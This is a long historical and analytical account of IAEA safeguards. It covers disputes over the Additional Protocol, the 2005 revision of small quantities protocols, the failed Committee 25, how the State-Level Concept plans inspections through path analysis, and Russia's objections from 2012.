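There is only slight textual evidence that states have a duty to accept the protocol. During the drafting, Algeria had the foreword changed from describing a model for states "willing to" strengthen safeguards to describing one designed "in order to" strengthen them. The final version also refers to protocols "that are to be concluded" by states with comprehensive agreements. Both wordings make signing look less optional. Yet Rosenthal and colleagues found that nobody had proposed or debated an obligation, and they consider any implied duty "at most ambiguous". So many cautious governments are unlikely to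 have accepted a major commitment through an edit that none of them discussed.

Supporters of a duty to accept the protocol have a better argument based on the NPT's purpose. Article III requires safeguards that can verify a state's promise not to build nuclear weapons. If the agency can give credible assurance about hidden material only where it has a protocol, a comprehensive safeguards agreement alone no longer meets that requirement. In June 2025 the European Union told the Board that comprehensive agreements together with Additional Protocols "represent the current verification standard under the NPT". It called the protocols indispensable and urged all remaining states to conclude them without delay.

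Opponents reply that Article III requires an agreement with the agency, and that states have met this requirement since the 1970s by following INFCIRC/153. They also argue that a better method does not become compulsory just because many countries have adopted it. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, has repeatedly insisted on distinguishing legal obligations from voluntary measures.

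The NPT parties addressed this disagreement at their 2010 review conference. They encouraged every state without a protocol to conclude one as soon as possible, but recorded that doing so was each state's sovereign decision and that a protocol became a legal obligation once in force. Resolutions of the IAEA General Conference have used similar language, and have described a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol together as the "enhanced verification standard" for states that have both. That qualification makes the protocol the standard only for states that have already accepted it. The EU's 2025 wording left the qualification out.

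The nuclear ban treaty, which entered into force in 2021, also does not require every party to have an Additional Protocol. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, non-nuclear-armed parties must have a comprehensive agreement, but they must keep an Additional Protocol only if they already had one when the treaty took effect. The treaty would require more of a country that gave up nuclear weapons and joined than of Brazil or Egypt. The former nuclear power would have to accept safeguards able to detect undeclared activities, which in practice means both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol.

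In 2025, 47 governments and the EU tried to strengthen the language before the 2026 review conference by submitting a joint working paper, *Strengthening the International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards*. The sponsors included the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Iraq, whose secret programme had started the reform. Russia, China, Egypt, Argentina and Brazil did not sign, nor did any other government from Latin America or any from sub-Saharan Africa. The list suggests that the old split between states with and without nuclear weapons has been replaced by one in which three nuclear-weapon states and many of their allies are asking everyone else to join.

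The conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes each failure to a single regional dispute, which in 2026 was over Iran. The protocol's status therefore probably did not cause the talks to fail, but their failure left the 2010 compromise as the last one that NPT members had accepted together.

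Individual suppliers can go further than these conferences because they can refuse to sell. Since 2005 Australia has made an Additional Protocol a condition for exporting uranium to non-nuclear-weapon states. The United States required the United Arab Emirates to have one before it would license nuclear exports there. The protocol remains legally voluntary under such conditions, which work only on countries that need something from a supplier that insists on it. Egypt bought the reactors for its first nuclear power station from Russia, which did not require a protocol.

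## Small quantities protocols and the failed Committee on Safeguards and Verification, 2005 to 2007

A small quantities protocol suspends duties under a comprehensive safeguards agreement for states that have little or no nuclear material, whereas the Additional Protocol adds duties to such an agreement. In June 2005 the Board created a committee to find further ways of strengthening safeguards, and in September it revised the standard text of small quantities protocols to close a gap that the Secretariat had identified. The committee met for 15 months but did not agree on any recommendations.

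### What the 1974 text suspended

The agency has concluded small quantities protocols since 1971 and published a standard text in 1974. According to Mayhew's *Proactive or Reactive*, a state qualified if it had no nuclear material in a facility, such as a reactor or fuel plant, and if its total holdings stayed below limits taken from INFCIRC/153. The limits were one kilogram of special fissionable material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), 10 tonnes of natural uranium, and 20 tonnes each of thorium and heavily depleted uranium.

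While the protocol applied, the state did not have to send the agency an initial report on its nuclear material, and the agency could not carry out inspections. This made sense for a small island country with no uranium, where regular reports and visits would have cost both sides money without producing any useful information. But the agency had to take each government's word that it qualified. A government could keep eight tonnes of natural uranium in a warehouse without reporting it, and if it had 12 tonnes, which was enough to disqualify it, inspectors had no right to go and check.

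Mayhew notes that the Iraq case had shown that even amounts below the limits could be useful in work on a weapon. The protocol also stayed in operation until nuclear material entered a facility, so a state could build a reactor while most of its safeguards agreement was suspended. The Board had addressed this problem of late notice for other states in 1992.

### The Board's decision of September 2005

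Secretariat officials had discussed this weakness internally during Programme 93+2, but Blix left the exemptions for small holders alone to avoid reopening settled agreements. The Secretariat first raised the matter formally in its safeguards report for 2003. In May 2005 Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix as Director General, gave the Board two options. It could stop approving small quantities protocols and encourage existing holders to give them up, or it could keep the protocols and correct the text.

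The Board agreed in June that the existing text was a weakness, but it wanted to know more about the practical consequences before choosing. Jacek Bylica, a vice-chair of the Board, consulted governments over the summer, and the Secretariat held a seminar in early September for all states with safeguards agreements. Some of the discussion concerned costs, both for the agency and for countries that had never set up a national system to account for nuclear material. Members also considered whether to act on a structural weakness alone, "rather than waiting for a country-specific problem to appear". On 20 September the Board decided to keep the protocols and change the text:

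| | 1974 text | 2005 text |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | No nuclear material in a facility; holdings below the limits | No existing or planned facility; same limits |
| Initial report on nuclear material | Suspended | Required |
| Inspections | Suspended | Allowed |
| When the protocol stops operating | When nuclear material enters a facility | When the state decides to build a facility or authorises construction |

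The Board could apply the new text to newcomers by refusing to approve anything else. Timor-Leste, for example, had the new version from the start when its comprehensive agreement entered into force in 2024–25. Changing existing protocols was harder because each state had to consent. The Board authorised the Director General to exchange letters with these states, so that each could accept the changes by replying, and called on all of them to do so as soon as possible.

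By the end of June 2006, according to the IAEA, seven states had accepted the revised text: Cape Verde, the Central African Republic, Comoros, Ecuador, Mali, Palau and Tajikistan. The Secretariat had by then written practical guidance and held three training events. The latest firm count, in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), is from 19 years later. On 30 June 2025, 86 states had protocols based on the revised text and 13 still had the original one. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026) confirms that some states still had the original text in June 2026.

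Most of the delay is probably because governments without a nuclear industry have few officials who deal with safeguards and gain little from the amendment. Saudi Arabia was a more serious case, because it wanted nuclear power and still had the old version of the protocol. It gave up its protocol between July 2024 and June 2025. In the same 12 months, Cyprus, Mongolia, Oman, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia amended theirs.

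The Secretariat could not make states reply to its letters, but it could choose what to report about those that didn't. It no longer draws a safeguards conclusion for any state with the old small quantities protocol text, on the grounds that it receives no initial report from such a state, cannot inspect there, and too much time has passed since the Board's decision. For 2024 the IAEA drew conclusions for 175 of 190 states, and the other 15 all had the old text. This puts some pressure on those 15, though a country with no nuclear trade may not care much whether it appears in the agency's annual statement.

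### From Bush's proposal to the Board's mandate

The other attempt at reform began with a smuggling scandal. On 4 February 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, admitted on television that he had run a network trafficking in nuclear weapons technology. The network had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. A week later President George W. Bush announced seven proposals against proliferation, including a special committee of the Board to "focus intensely on safeguards and verification". Only governments "in good standing with the IAEA" would belong to it, which would have kept out Iran, which the agency was then investigating.

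The United States needed 16 months to get the committee approved. Boureston and Ferguson describe the concessions Washington made in their late 2005 article, *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards*. It dropped the restriction on membership in February 2005 after other governments insisted that the committee be open. China wanted the committee only to advise the Board, without interfering in the Board's role, and wanted the agency to keep its balance between preventing proliferation and promoting civilian nuclear technology. The final arrangement made the committee purely advisory.

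When the Board created the committee on 17 June 2005, many members added conditions to their consent:

- The committee would not duplicate the work of SAGSI.
- It would not duplicate or interfere with the work of the Secretariat's safeguards department.
- It would adopt no measure that made states more reluctant to conclude Additional Protocols.
- Any interested member state could take part.
- It would not reopen or revoke the decisions of Committee 24.

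Each condition addressed a reasonable concern, but together they ruled out most of the obvious subjects. The new committee could not take up technical advice, which was SAGSI's job, daily practice, which was the Secretariat's, or the contents of the protocol, which Committee 24 had settled eight years earlier. The last condition was awkward after the Khan affair, because Committee 24 had left most dual-use equipment off the protocol's lists, and a smuggling network could exploit that gap.

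The Advisory Committee on Safeguards and Verification, known as Committee 25, was to consider "ways and means" of strengthening safeguards and make recommendations to the Board. It had two years, with the possibility of an extension. Some members thought this broad mandate would let the committee propose significant changes, while others complained that the mandate was unclear.

### Twelve meetings

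The committee first met on 11 November 2005. The Board's chair, Yukiya Amano of Japan, was supposed to lead it but declined, and members agreed on Taous Feroukhi of Algeria. ElBaradei asked for recommendations on uniform legal authority, staff and money, new technology, and access to information. Western governments wanted the committee to work towards Additional Protocols in every country. Developing countries wanted it to decide by consensus and protect the right to peaceful nuclear technology. Delegations mostly repeated what they had said in June.

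The Secretariat distributed its first proposals, covering three fields, shortly before the third meeting, on 17 January 2006. Many delegations complained that they had not had time to study them.

The Secretariat asked members to support improvements to its laboratory at Seibersdorf and to expand the network of national laboratories that analyse environmental samples. According to the IAEA, the number of samples had risen from just over 200 in 2000 to more than 750 in 2005, and results took an average of eight months, against a target of three. In April 2006 the unit at Seibersdorf that analyses particles with an ion-beam instrument had to close temporarily because the agency lacked qualified staff.

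It called on governments to share more satellite images voluntarily and to give the agency more say in when and where satellites took them. It also called for specialised training for the agency's analysts and proposed studying whether the agency could receive images directly from ground stations.

The proposals on trade came closest to addressing the problem Khan had exposed. Under them, governments would voluntarily tell the agency about enquiries from would-be buyers and exports they had refused. A covert buyer usually approaches several suppliers, so a report of a refused sale in one country can help the agency understand a purchase in another. The Secretariat also suggested that members consider whether the protocol's two lists of reportable activities and equipment needed updating.

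These first proposals were mostly requests for money or voluntary help, and members worried mainly about the cost. They discussed the laboratories at length and adjourned without deciding anything.

By the fourth meeting, delegates were protesting that the committee still had no programme of work. Feroukhi warned that the committee's credibility depended on substance and that it should "avoid meetings where only generalities were voiced". At the committee's request, the Secretariat wrote two more notes. One reviewed how the agency had carried out the reforms adopted since 1991 and made 11 proposals, and the other made six proposals on satellite imagery.

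At the fifth and sixth meetings, the chair and some members suggested sending technical questions to working groups, but other members blocked the idea. The committee then asked the Secretariat to rearrange its proposals into a single list under three headings: measures within the existing legal framework, voluntary actions, and expansions of the agency's technical capabilities. The Secretariat did so and split one proposal in two, but otherwise left the contents unchanged. The committee argued over this list for the rest of its existence.

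On 14 February 2007, at the committee's eleventh meeting, the chair announced that members could not agree on the wording of any recommendation. One meeting remained, the twelfth, for a report summarising the committee's activities. In her closing summary, the chair thanked the Secretariat for its papers and mentioned "an interesting and useful exchange of views".

Some of the work went ahead anyway because it needed only the consent of the states involved. By June 2006, nine states were giving the Secretariat information on nuclear trade or discussing how they might do so.

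### Why the committee failed

Mayhew, who studied the committee's official records, thinks that politics dominated it from the beginning, "in no small part due to the US invasion of Iraq". This is plausible. The United States had justified the war by pointing to Iraqi weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, and two years later it was asking other governments to support its plan for better inspections. The Non-Aligned Movement repeatedly told the committee that it rejected unilateralism, probably referring to the war. This evidence is indirect, though, and Mayhew cites no delegation that opposed a measure because the United States wanted it. By 2006, the proposals before the committee also came from the Secretariat.

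The dispute over Iran clearly affected the committee's membership. Bush had wanted to exclude Iran, other governments refused to exclude anyone, and Iran then expressed interest in taking part. Boureston and Ferguson expected trouble from Iran, and also from Belarus, Cuba and Syria, which had recently joined the Board. In February 2006, between the committee's second and third sessions, the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. These events probably strained relations on the committee, but the political complaints Mayhew found in the records concerned other matters, such as Israel's nuclear status and the slow pace of disarmament. He does not list Iran among the causes of failure, so the evidence that it was one is mainly the timing.

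Another view was that the agency should put the Additional Protocol into effect before looking for anything new. In late November 2005, 106 states had signed a protocol, but only 69 had one in force. The Board's conditions in June 2005 partly reflected this concern, since they protected both the protocol's prospects and Committee 24's decisions. This view helps explain why the committee's mandate was so narrow. It doesn't explain the deadlock over the Secretariat's list as well, because better laboratories and more satellite images would have helped the agency use the protocol. Some governments may also have had the opposite worry, since a state that considered the protocol voluntary had little reason to help a committee that Western members wanted to use to promote it.

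The records contain more about money than about any of these disputes. The Non-Aligned Movement insisted that the committee's decisions should not affect the budget, and developing countries often repeated that verification should not take funds from technical cooperation. Members spent much of the early meetings discussing how to pay for the committee itself. Their mood was already poor after the NPT review conference of May 2005, where states without nuclear weapons had complained bitterly about disarmament. According to Mayhew, any proposal that seemed to add to developing countries' obligations met immediate resistance.

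The best-supported explanation for the committee's failure is that it had no specific text to negotiate. Committee 24 had started with a draft and several years of consultation behind it, whereas Committee 25 started with the whole subject of safeguards, and delegates were still calling for a programme of work at its last substantive meeting. Boureston and Ferguson called the lack of a clear agenda the committee's biggest problem after only one session, so this diagnosis does not depend on hindsight.

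Still, this explanation is incomplete. The mandate was vague partly because of the distrust, since governments created the committee without agreeing on what it should do. For most of its existence, the committee also had written proposals to consider, some of them quite modest. Members who wanted results could have followed the chair's suggestion and sent these to working groups if other members had not blocked it. A better agenda would not necessarily have changed the minds of those who did.

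The decision on small quantities protocols shows that the political climate of 2005 did not make reform impossible. The Board made it four months after the same bitter NPT conference and three months after creating Committee 25. ElBaradei had described one fault and offered two remedies, and the Secretariat had new wording ready for one of them. Governments could see what they were agreeing to, and the Board approved the change with little dispute.

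But the Board also had an easier decision than Committee 25 did. The new duties fell on countries with few nuclear activities, and any country that already had a protocol could keep the old text by not answering the letter. Committee 25 was asking its own members to pay for laboratories and share satellite images and trade information.

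## How the State-Level Concept works

While governments argued in Committee 25 about giving inspectors new tools, the Secretariat was changing how it used the existing ones. It had planned inspections mainly facility by facility, from a standard list of tasks. Under the State-Level Concept, as it has called the new approach since 2004, it plans them around what a country could do with its nuclear programme as a whole.

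### The Safeguards Criteria

The Secretariat developed the standard list, the Safeguards Criteria, in the late 1980s. The Criteria set how often inspectors visited each type of facility and how much they checked there, depending on the quantity and kind of nuclear material. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (GOV/2014/41, 2014) gives the fullest account of how the Criteria worked and what replaced them.

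Inspectors count nuclear material in "significant quantities", each the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The standard values are 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kilograms in low-enriched uranium. In 2014 the agency had 193,467 significant quantities under safeguards, according to *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (IAEA, 2015).

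A timeliness goal is the time within which the agency aims to detect the sudden diversion of a significant quantity. It reflects how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon:

- One month for "direct use" material that has not been irradiated in a reactor, such as separated plutonium or fresh, highly enriched fuel.
- Three months for irradiated direct use material, such as the plutonium in spent fuel, which a state would first have to separate.
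- One year for "indirect use" material, such as natural or low-enriched uranium, which a state would first have to enrich or irradiate.

The Criteria also require inspectors to have a 90, 50 or 20 per cent chance of noticing that nuclear material has been removed, depending on the material involved and the purpose of the inspection. The level chosen greatly affects how many items they must check. Suppose a pond holds 500 spent fuel assemblies, and a state would need to remove two of them to obtain 8 kilograms of plutonium. If inspectors pick assemblies at random and always recognise a dummy, they must check 342 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two. They must check 147 for a 50 per cent chance and 53 for a 20 per cent chance.

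The Secretariat wrote the Criteria on the assumption that any state might have all the skills needed to build a weapon. Two countries with identical reactors therefore received much the same inspections, even if their industries were very different. This made inspections predictable and easy to defend as fair. But the Criteria listed tasks without giving their purpose, and the Secretariat later acknowledged that its staff had concentrated on completing the list.

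### From state evaluations to a new name

The Secretariat began to look at countries as a whole after the discoveries in Iraq. In 1995 it produced its first state evaluation report, a type of report in which it compares everything the agency knows about a country, including its declarations, inspection results and published research, to see whether the information is consistent. In 1999 it drew the first "broader conclusion", a finding that all the nuclear material in a state had remained in peaceful activities.

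Once the Secretariat had drawn a broader conclusion about a state, it had a reason to inspect less there. Integrated safeguards put into practice SAGSI's 1993 idea of checking spent fuel less often in such states. The Secretariat developed this framework between 1999 and 2001, first applied it in Australia in 2001 and presented it to the Board in 2002. Each state under integrated safeguards had its own state-level approach, an internal document setting out the objectives and measures for that state.

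These early approaches were less tailored than their name suggests. The Criteria, with some reductions, still determined most of the work at declared facilities. *IAEA Safeguards System*, a paper by Bytchkov and Cooley from a Russian-American expert dialogue, describes the first version as a "formal superposition" of the Additional Protocol's measures on the older facility inspections.

The Secretariat introduced the term "State-Level Concept" to the Board in its safeguards report for 2004 and said it intended to extend state-level approaches to all states with comprehensive agreements. For the rest of the decade it concentrated on states that were bringing protocols into force. In 2010 it turned to a larger change, planning inspections from objectives instead of from the Criteria. It described this method to the Board in *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation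 at the State Level* (2013) and, after several governments objected, in the longer GOV/2014/41.

At that point 53 states had state-level approaches, all of them under integrated safeguards. The Secretariat finished updating these approaches in 2016. By the end of 2018 it had developed approaches for 130 states, which held 97 per cent of the nuclear material under safeguards in states with comprehensive agreements (IAEA 2019). Progress then slowed, and the IAEA's *Development of a Safeguards approach* gives a total of 133 for the end of 2022.

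The Secretariat had no state-level approaches for some of the most difficult countries. According to Bytchkov and Cooley, 44 states had a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol at the end of 2019. Of these, 34 had small quantities protocols, and the Secretariat had written approaches for 27 of them. It had written none for the ten states without small quantities protocols, which included countries with larger programmes, such as Brazil, Argentina and Iran.

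### How the Secretariat plans inspections for a state

A team called a state evaluation group is responsible for each country. It starts from "generic objectives", which are the same for every state with the same type of agreement:

| Agreement | What the agency aims to detect |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive | Diversion of declared material; undeclared production or processing at declared places; undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state |
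| Item-specific | Diversion of the material under safeguards; misuse of the facilities and other items under safeguards |
| Voluntary offer | Withdrawal of material from the selected facilities, except as the agreement allows |

For a state with a comprehensive agreement, the group then carries out an acquisition path analysis. It identifies the technically plausible paths by which the state could obtain material for a weapon and divides each into steps. According to Bytchkov and Cooley, the Secretariat counts a path as plausible if the state could use it to obtain a significant quantity of weapons-usable material within five years. The analysis does not cover bomb design, and the Secretariat insists that it involves no judgement about whether a government wants a bomb.

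GOV/2014/41 gives the example of a country with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. The country could divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets in a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor to produce plutonium, and separate the plutonium in a secret laboratory. Detecting each step becomes a "technical objective" for inspectors, who look for the missing uranium, the target workshop, misuse of the reactor and the plutonium separation, and finding any one of these could expose the whole path.

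For states with item-specific or voluntary offer agreements, the group uses a narrower diversion path analysis. It considers only how a state could remove material from safeguarded facilities or, under an item-specific agreement, misuse those facilities.

The group next ranks the technical objectives. An objective gets higher priority if it concerns material close to weapons use, if the state has the skills to take the step the objective is meant to detect, or if it covers several paths at once. The group also considers how well the agency can detect that step. The group then chooses measures, preferably more than one for each objective so that it can compare their costs. To look for secret reprocessing, for instance, inspectors could examine the shielded cells at a declared research centre, take environmental samples or search scientific journals for work on separating plutonium. If the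 state has an Additional Protocol, they could also request complementary access.

These choices go into an annual plan, which the group revises if an inspection or a satellite image raises a new question. The Secretariat discusses the relevant parts with the state, especially any change to inspections, but doesn't share the approach itself. Afterwards, it evaluates whether inspectors did the planned work and whether it met the objectives.

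At the end of the cycle, the group writes a state evaluation report for its division director to approve. An internal committee reviews the report and recommends a conclusion to the Director General, who reports the conclusions for all states to the Board each year.

In GOV/2014/41 the Secretariat promised that this procedure would create no new rights or obligations and would not replace an Additional Protocol. It could change only how often and how thoroughly inspectors use the measures that each agreement already allows. The agency can still vary its inspections considerably, because the maximum inspection effort that a comprehensive agreement allows for certain types of facility is often much higher than the agency needs.

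### The six state-specific factors

Under the Criteria, differences between countries had little influence on the inspection schedule. A state-level approach takes account of six "state-specific factors", and the Secretariat has promised to use no others:

1. The type of safeguards agreement, and the conclusion the agency has drawn about the state.
2. The state's nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities, including its facilities, material, research and trade.
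3. The technical capabilities of the national or regional authority that accounts for nuclear material, such as whether it has its own inspectors and measuring equipment.
4. The agency's ability to use certain measures in the state, such as remote monitoring or unannounced inspections.
5. The nature and scope of cooperation between the state and the agency.
6. The agency's experience of carrying out safeguards there, including unresolved discrepancies, delayed samples, power cuts and local security problems.

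Cooperation is the factor most open to a charge of bias. The Secretariat tried to limit the factor to things it could document: whether reports arrive complete and on time, whether inspectors get visas and access, and whether the state answers questions. The definition also covers the agency's own conduct, such as how promptly it reports inspection results to the state. The list is reasonable and doesn't include political friendliness, but it provides no way to weigh late reports against a refused visit. Bytchkov and Cooley found it unclear how the Secretariat assesses the factors and applies them to an individual country.

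### An invented example

Suppose a country has a research reactor with 30 kilograms of uranium-235 in fresh, highly enriched fuel. It also has a power reactor that runs on low-enriched uranium, a pond for that reactor's spent fuel, and a separate store of older spent fuel. The pond and the store each contain more than one significant quantity of plutonium.

Under the Criteria, the timeliness goals call for monthly checks of the highly enriched fuel and quarterly checks of the pond and the store. That makes 12, four and four visits, or 20 a year. Inspectors can do the yearly check of the power reactor's fresh fuel on one of the quarterly visits. (A real schedule would also depend on refuelling dates, seals and cameras.)

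Under a state-level approach, the evaluation group considers four paths:

- The state takes the fresh, highly enriched fuel and converts it into metal.
- It removes spent fuel from the pond or the store and reprocesses it in a secret plant.
- It secretly irradiates uranium in the research reactor and reprocesses that.
- It takes fresh fuel from the power reactor and enriches it further in a secret centrifuge plant.

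The country has never worked on centrifuges, and the group estimates that it would need eight years to build a plant. That exceeds the five-year limit, so the group drops the enrichment path and keeps the other three.

If the agency has not drawn a broader conclusion about the country, the Criteria remain the main basis for inspections at its declared facilities, and the annual plan must cover every objective on all three paths. The agency still makes the 20 visits and also searches for signs of a secret reprocessing plant, which it can do better if the country has an Additional Protocol.

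A broader conclusion can justify fewer checks on the spent fuel, because the agency has found no sign of a reprocessing plant, and without one the state could not quickly use the plutonium. The group might replace the quarterly checks with one visit a year to each place and one unannounced visit to one of the two, chosen at random. It would probably keep the monthly checks on the highly enriched fuel, since a state could use that material without reprocessing or further enrichment.

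| | Criteria | State-level approach, no broader conclusion | State-level approach, broader conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reactor | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Power reactor and pond | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Separate spent fuel store | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Random visit to the pond or store | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Inspections a year | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Objectives pursued each year | Tasks set by facility type | All, on every plausible path | Selected ones |

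The last column is only illustrative, because real state-level approaches are confidential. It shows why the operator of a large nuclear industry would value a broader conclusion, and what risk the agency takes. If the agency has missed a reprocessing plant, it has also reduced its checks on the fuel the plant would use.

### Effects on inspection effort

The IAEA gave the Board the following comparison in 2014 as evidence that integrated safeguards had made inspections more efficient:

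| Group of states | Number | Share of all safeguarded material | Share of safeguards budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under integrated safeguards | 53 | 75% | About 50% |
| Additional Protocol but no broader conclusion | 54 | About 2% | About 8% |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 55 | 2% | More than 20% |

Relative to their share of the material, states with only a comprehensive agreement cost at least 15 times as much to safeguard as those under integrated safeguards. But the planning method explains only part of that difference. Countries with large nuclear industries hold much of their material as spent fuel at a limited number of sites, which is cheap to check per significant quantity. The states with only a comprehensive agreement included Iran, which needed far more attention than its stocks alone would suggest. Comparing the same countries before and after integrated safeguards would give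 better evidence, but the Secretariat did not provide that comparison with these figures.

It also told the Board in 2013 that inspection effort on the ground was generally lower under the newer approaches than under the first integrated safeguards, but did not say by how much. It reported that evaluating all the information about a state had exposed undeclared material or activities "in a number of cases".

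The IAEA spent 12,734 days in the field in 2014, including travel and rest, up 8 per cent from 11,777 in 2013, while the amount of material under safeguards rose by less than 3 per cent. Extra monitoring in Iran, under an interim nuclear deal that took effect in January 2014, may explain part of the increase in fieldwork.

Over a longer period, the number of visits per location may have fallen slightly. In 2014 the agency made 2,810 inspections, design checks and complementary access visits, and had 1,267 facilities and other accounting areas under safeguards. In 2025 it made nearly 3,000 such visits and had more than 1,400 such locations. A decline in visits per location would be expected if the new planning saves effort, but inspections in Iran stopped in June 2025, which would also have lowered that year's total.

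New equipment also complicates the comparison, because cameras and sensors that send data to Vienna can replace some visits regardless of how the Secretariat plans the rest. At the end of 2013, the agency had 278 remote monitoring systems working at 123 facilities. The largest savings also depend on the broader conclusion, which few countries have gained recently. The agency drew it for 65 states for 2014 and 75 for 2024, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*.

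### The judgement in path analysis

The main technical criticism is that the results depend on who does the analysis. Bytchkov and Cooley point out that each evaluation group must judge what a country can do technically and how long it would need to develop a skill it lacks. In the invented example, the group dropped the enrichment path because it expected a centrifuge plant to take eight years. Another group, looking at a similar country, might estimate four years. It would then keep the path, add objectives for detecting a centrifuge plant and perhaps check fresh fuel more often. The difference in estimates alone would lead to different inspections for the two countries.

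Safeguards relied on judgement before the State-Level Concept. The Secretariat used path analysis in the 1980s to write the Criteria, and its timeliness goals rested on estimates of how fast a state could make a weapon. But it made those judgements once and applied them everywhere, so a mistake affected all countries. Under the State-Level Concept, a group can use better knowledge of one country to correct a poor general assumption, but it can also make an error that nobody outside the Secretariat will notice. Bytchkov and Cooley noted that no one had independently assessed the state-level approaches, which even the states concerned cannot read in full.

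The Secretariat had some protection against inconsistency from the start. Evaluation groups worked from an internal guide to path analysis, according to the IAEA conference paper *Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity* (2014), and a committee reviewed new approaches. From 2018 the Secretariat put more effort into common standards. That July the Director General gave the Board a report on what the agency had learned from updating the approaches for states under integrated safeguards. The same year, the IAEA's research and development plan listed among its top priorities the ability to use "performance targets" to work out how often and how thoroughly to inspect.

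A performance target is the standard inspectors must meet for a particular objective. For example, the Secretariat could require a 90 per cent chance of detecting the loss of highly enriched fuel within a month, but only a 20 per cent chance of detecting the loss of spent fuel within a year where no reprocessing plant seemed likely. If the Secretariat used the same target for every path with the same priority, two groups that agreed on the ranking would reach similar inspection plans, but different groups could still rank the paths differently.

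In *Implementation of Safeguards at the State level* (2019), senior IAEA officials Aparo and Renis reported that the agency was still adding to its guidance and procedures to make state-level safeguards approaches more consistent. A related paper by Renis and Aparo, *Enhancing Consistency In The Development Of State-level Safeguards Approaches*, covers changes to the methods and internal standards for writing these approaches. The agency had also revised its template for state evaluation reports. Groups now had to record how they used the state-specific factors, whether the path analysis was still valid and how effective the planned measures had been.

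Bytchkov and Cooley thought these changes would address some of their concerns if the Secretariat explained the changes to member states. They still wanted standard methods for judging a country's capabilities and estimating how long each step would take. They also wanted the annual safeguards report to give more detail on how well the agency had met its objectives in each state.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, had made a similar complaint about the annual report (FDD 2017). It objected that the rules for integrated safeguards still contained minimum quantity and timeliness goals, but that the report no longer showed whether inspectors had met them. This criticism is fair, because governments need some such measure to tell a well-aimed reduction in inspections from a simple cut. But publishing the full list of objectives and targets for each country would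 let a government see which paths inspectors were watching least.

The work on common standards was still unfinished seven years after the 2018 research plan. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025*, a one-page list of priorities, includes further developing and aligning "safeguards approaches, processes, tools and methodologies".

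## The objections of Russia and others to the State-Level Concept, 2012 to 2014

No government seriously challenged the State-Level Concept for seven years after the Secretariat introduced the term to the Board. Russia attacked it in June 2012, when the Board met to discuss the latest annual report. Some of those present later described "a state of profound shock" to Mark Hibbs, a nuclear analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington. Hibbs wrote in *Russia's Safeguards Problem* (2012) that in November several people in Vienna still did not understand exactly what Russia objected to.

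### Why the dispute began in 2012

Part of the cause was how the Secretariat had described its work. *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (Mayhew 2021), which draws on interviews with former officials and diplomats, traces the misunderstanding to a 2010 speech by Herman Nackaerts, then head of the safeguards department. Nackaerts told a symposium that existing methods were "still very much prescriptive and criteria driven" and that the agency had to develop its approach further. He probably wanted to publicise work already under way, but governments could easily conclude that he was announcing a new system.

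In the same year his department presented a strategic plan for 2012 to 2023, under which it would extend the concept to all states. The Secretariat had mentioned this aim before, but had so far written state-level approaches only for countries with a broader conclusion, which could expect fewer routine inspections in return. The plan would add countries that had no Additional Protocol and so could not expect this reduction, among them Brazil, Argentina, Egypt, Iran and Syria.

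The report the Board received in June 2012 also gave more operational detail than the previous one, including on the state-specific factors and the state evaluation groups. The Secretariat had not consulted the Board about these internal procedures.

The changing terminology made matters worse. The Secretariat had used "information-driven safeguards", "integrated safeguards", "State-Level Concept" and "State-Level Approach", and according to a Carnegie Endowment (2012) article, "only cognoscenti" understood the difference between the last two. "Information-driven" caused the most trouble because some governments took it to mean that intelligence would drive inspections. SAGSI, the agency's advisory group, had discussed the term as an alternative to "risk-informed", which it feared would suggest subjective judgement. The Secretariat stopped using "information-driven" after 2011.

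Governments had received plenty of notice. The General Conference had welcomed the use of "all other information available to the Agency" in 2001, and the NPT review conference of 2010 had praised state-level approaches by name. But as Mayhew points out, the annual safeguards report is long and technical, and a diplomat in a small mission in Vienna may cover many subjects for a few years before moving on. This reasonably explains why small countries missed the notice, but it explains less well why Russia did, since Russia described itself as one of the originators of the safeguards system.

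Two disputes in 2011 had given critics concrete examples of the IAEA relying on information from other governments. In June, the Board found Syria in non-compliance over a building that Israel had bombed, in a case that rested largely on American intelligence. In November, the Secretariat published a detailed account of possible weapons work in Iran, based partly on information from other governments. Governments that distrusted either finding had reason to scrutinize a plan to evaluate every state using all available sources.

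### What the different governments wanted

The critics did not share a single programme. On 18 September 2012 the General Conference's main drafting committee went through that year's safeguards resolution, and the IAEA's record of the meeting shows what each of them asked for:

- Brazil wanted a passage stressing the Secretariat's duty to apply safeguards strictly in accordance with the relevant agreements, to balance the duties of states.
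- Iran supported Brazil. It also wanted the text to say that the agency, and not only its members, had legal obligations.
- Russia asked the committee to restore a paragraph from the 2010 resolution and to drop another as self-evident.
- Syria supported Russia on the older paragraph and wanted to bring back a second one.
- Argentina objected to a change from "that State" to "the State" in the passage describing a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol as the enhanced verification standard.

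Egypt only asked about the same change. Britain answered that nobody had intended a new meaning, and the committee restored "that State". The older phrase made it a little clearer that the standard applied only to a country that had accepted both instruments, which Argentina and Egypt had not done.

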